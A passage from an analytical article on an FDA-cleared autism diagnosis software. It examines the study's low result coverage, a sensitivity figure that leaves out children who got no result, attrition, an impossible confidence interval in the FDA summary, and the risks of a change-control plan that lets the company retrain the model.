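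| Negative | 1 | 56 |
| No result | 58 | 232 |

The software returned a result for 135 children (32% coverage), and 16 of those results were wrong. Its reported sensitivity of 98.4% excludes the children who got no result. It identified 63 of all 122 children with autism, or 52%.

Even this table can't show whether the software withheld results in the right cases. Specialists established whether each of the 290 children without a result had autism, but the summary doesn't report what results the software would have given if it couldn't withhold them. If 280 of those results would have been correct, nearly all of the handovers were needless, but if only half would have been correct, withholding was clearly sensible. The software compares a score between 1 and 6 with two thresholds, so the company could probably work out the missing results by applying a single cut-off to the withheld cases.

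The study also lost 40% of the 711 children who enrolled, partly because of the pandemic. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Digital Health Technologies*, an insurer's policy document, adds that it is unclear how the test fits into the usual route to a diagnosis and what referral should follow. The study didn't measure how long families then wait for a specialist, which is what matters for most of them.

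In April 2025 the FDA cleared the same software with a PCCP that lets the company retrain the model and move its thresholds. One stated aim is to give more children an answer while at least maintaining the share of positive and negative results that are correct. No new clinical testing supported the application. The published summary reports that 31.76% of children get an answer, with an impossible confidence interval of 63.58% to 87.67%, which excludes the estimate. The original figures imply an interval of roughly 27% to 36%.

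The PCCP requires the company to test each change. But if an update doubled the number of answers and the same share of them were wrong, wrong answers would rise from 16 to 32 for every 425 children. Families facing a long wait for a specialist might accept that in return for more answers. To decide, they would need to know the number of errors among all the children tested as well as the error rate among those who got a result.
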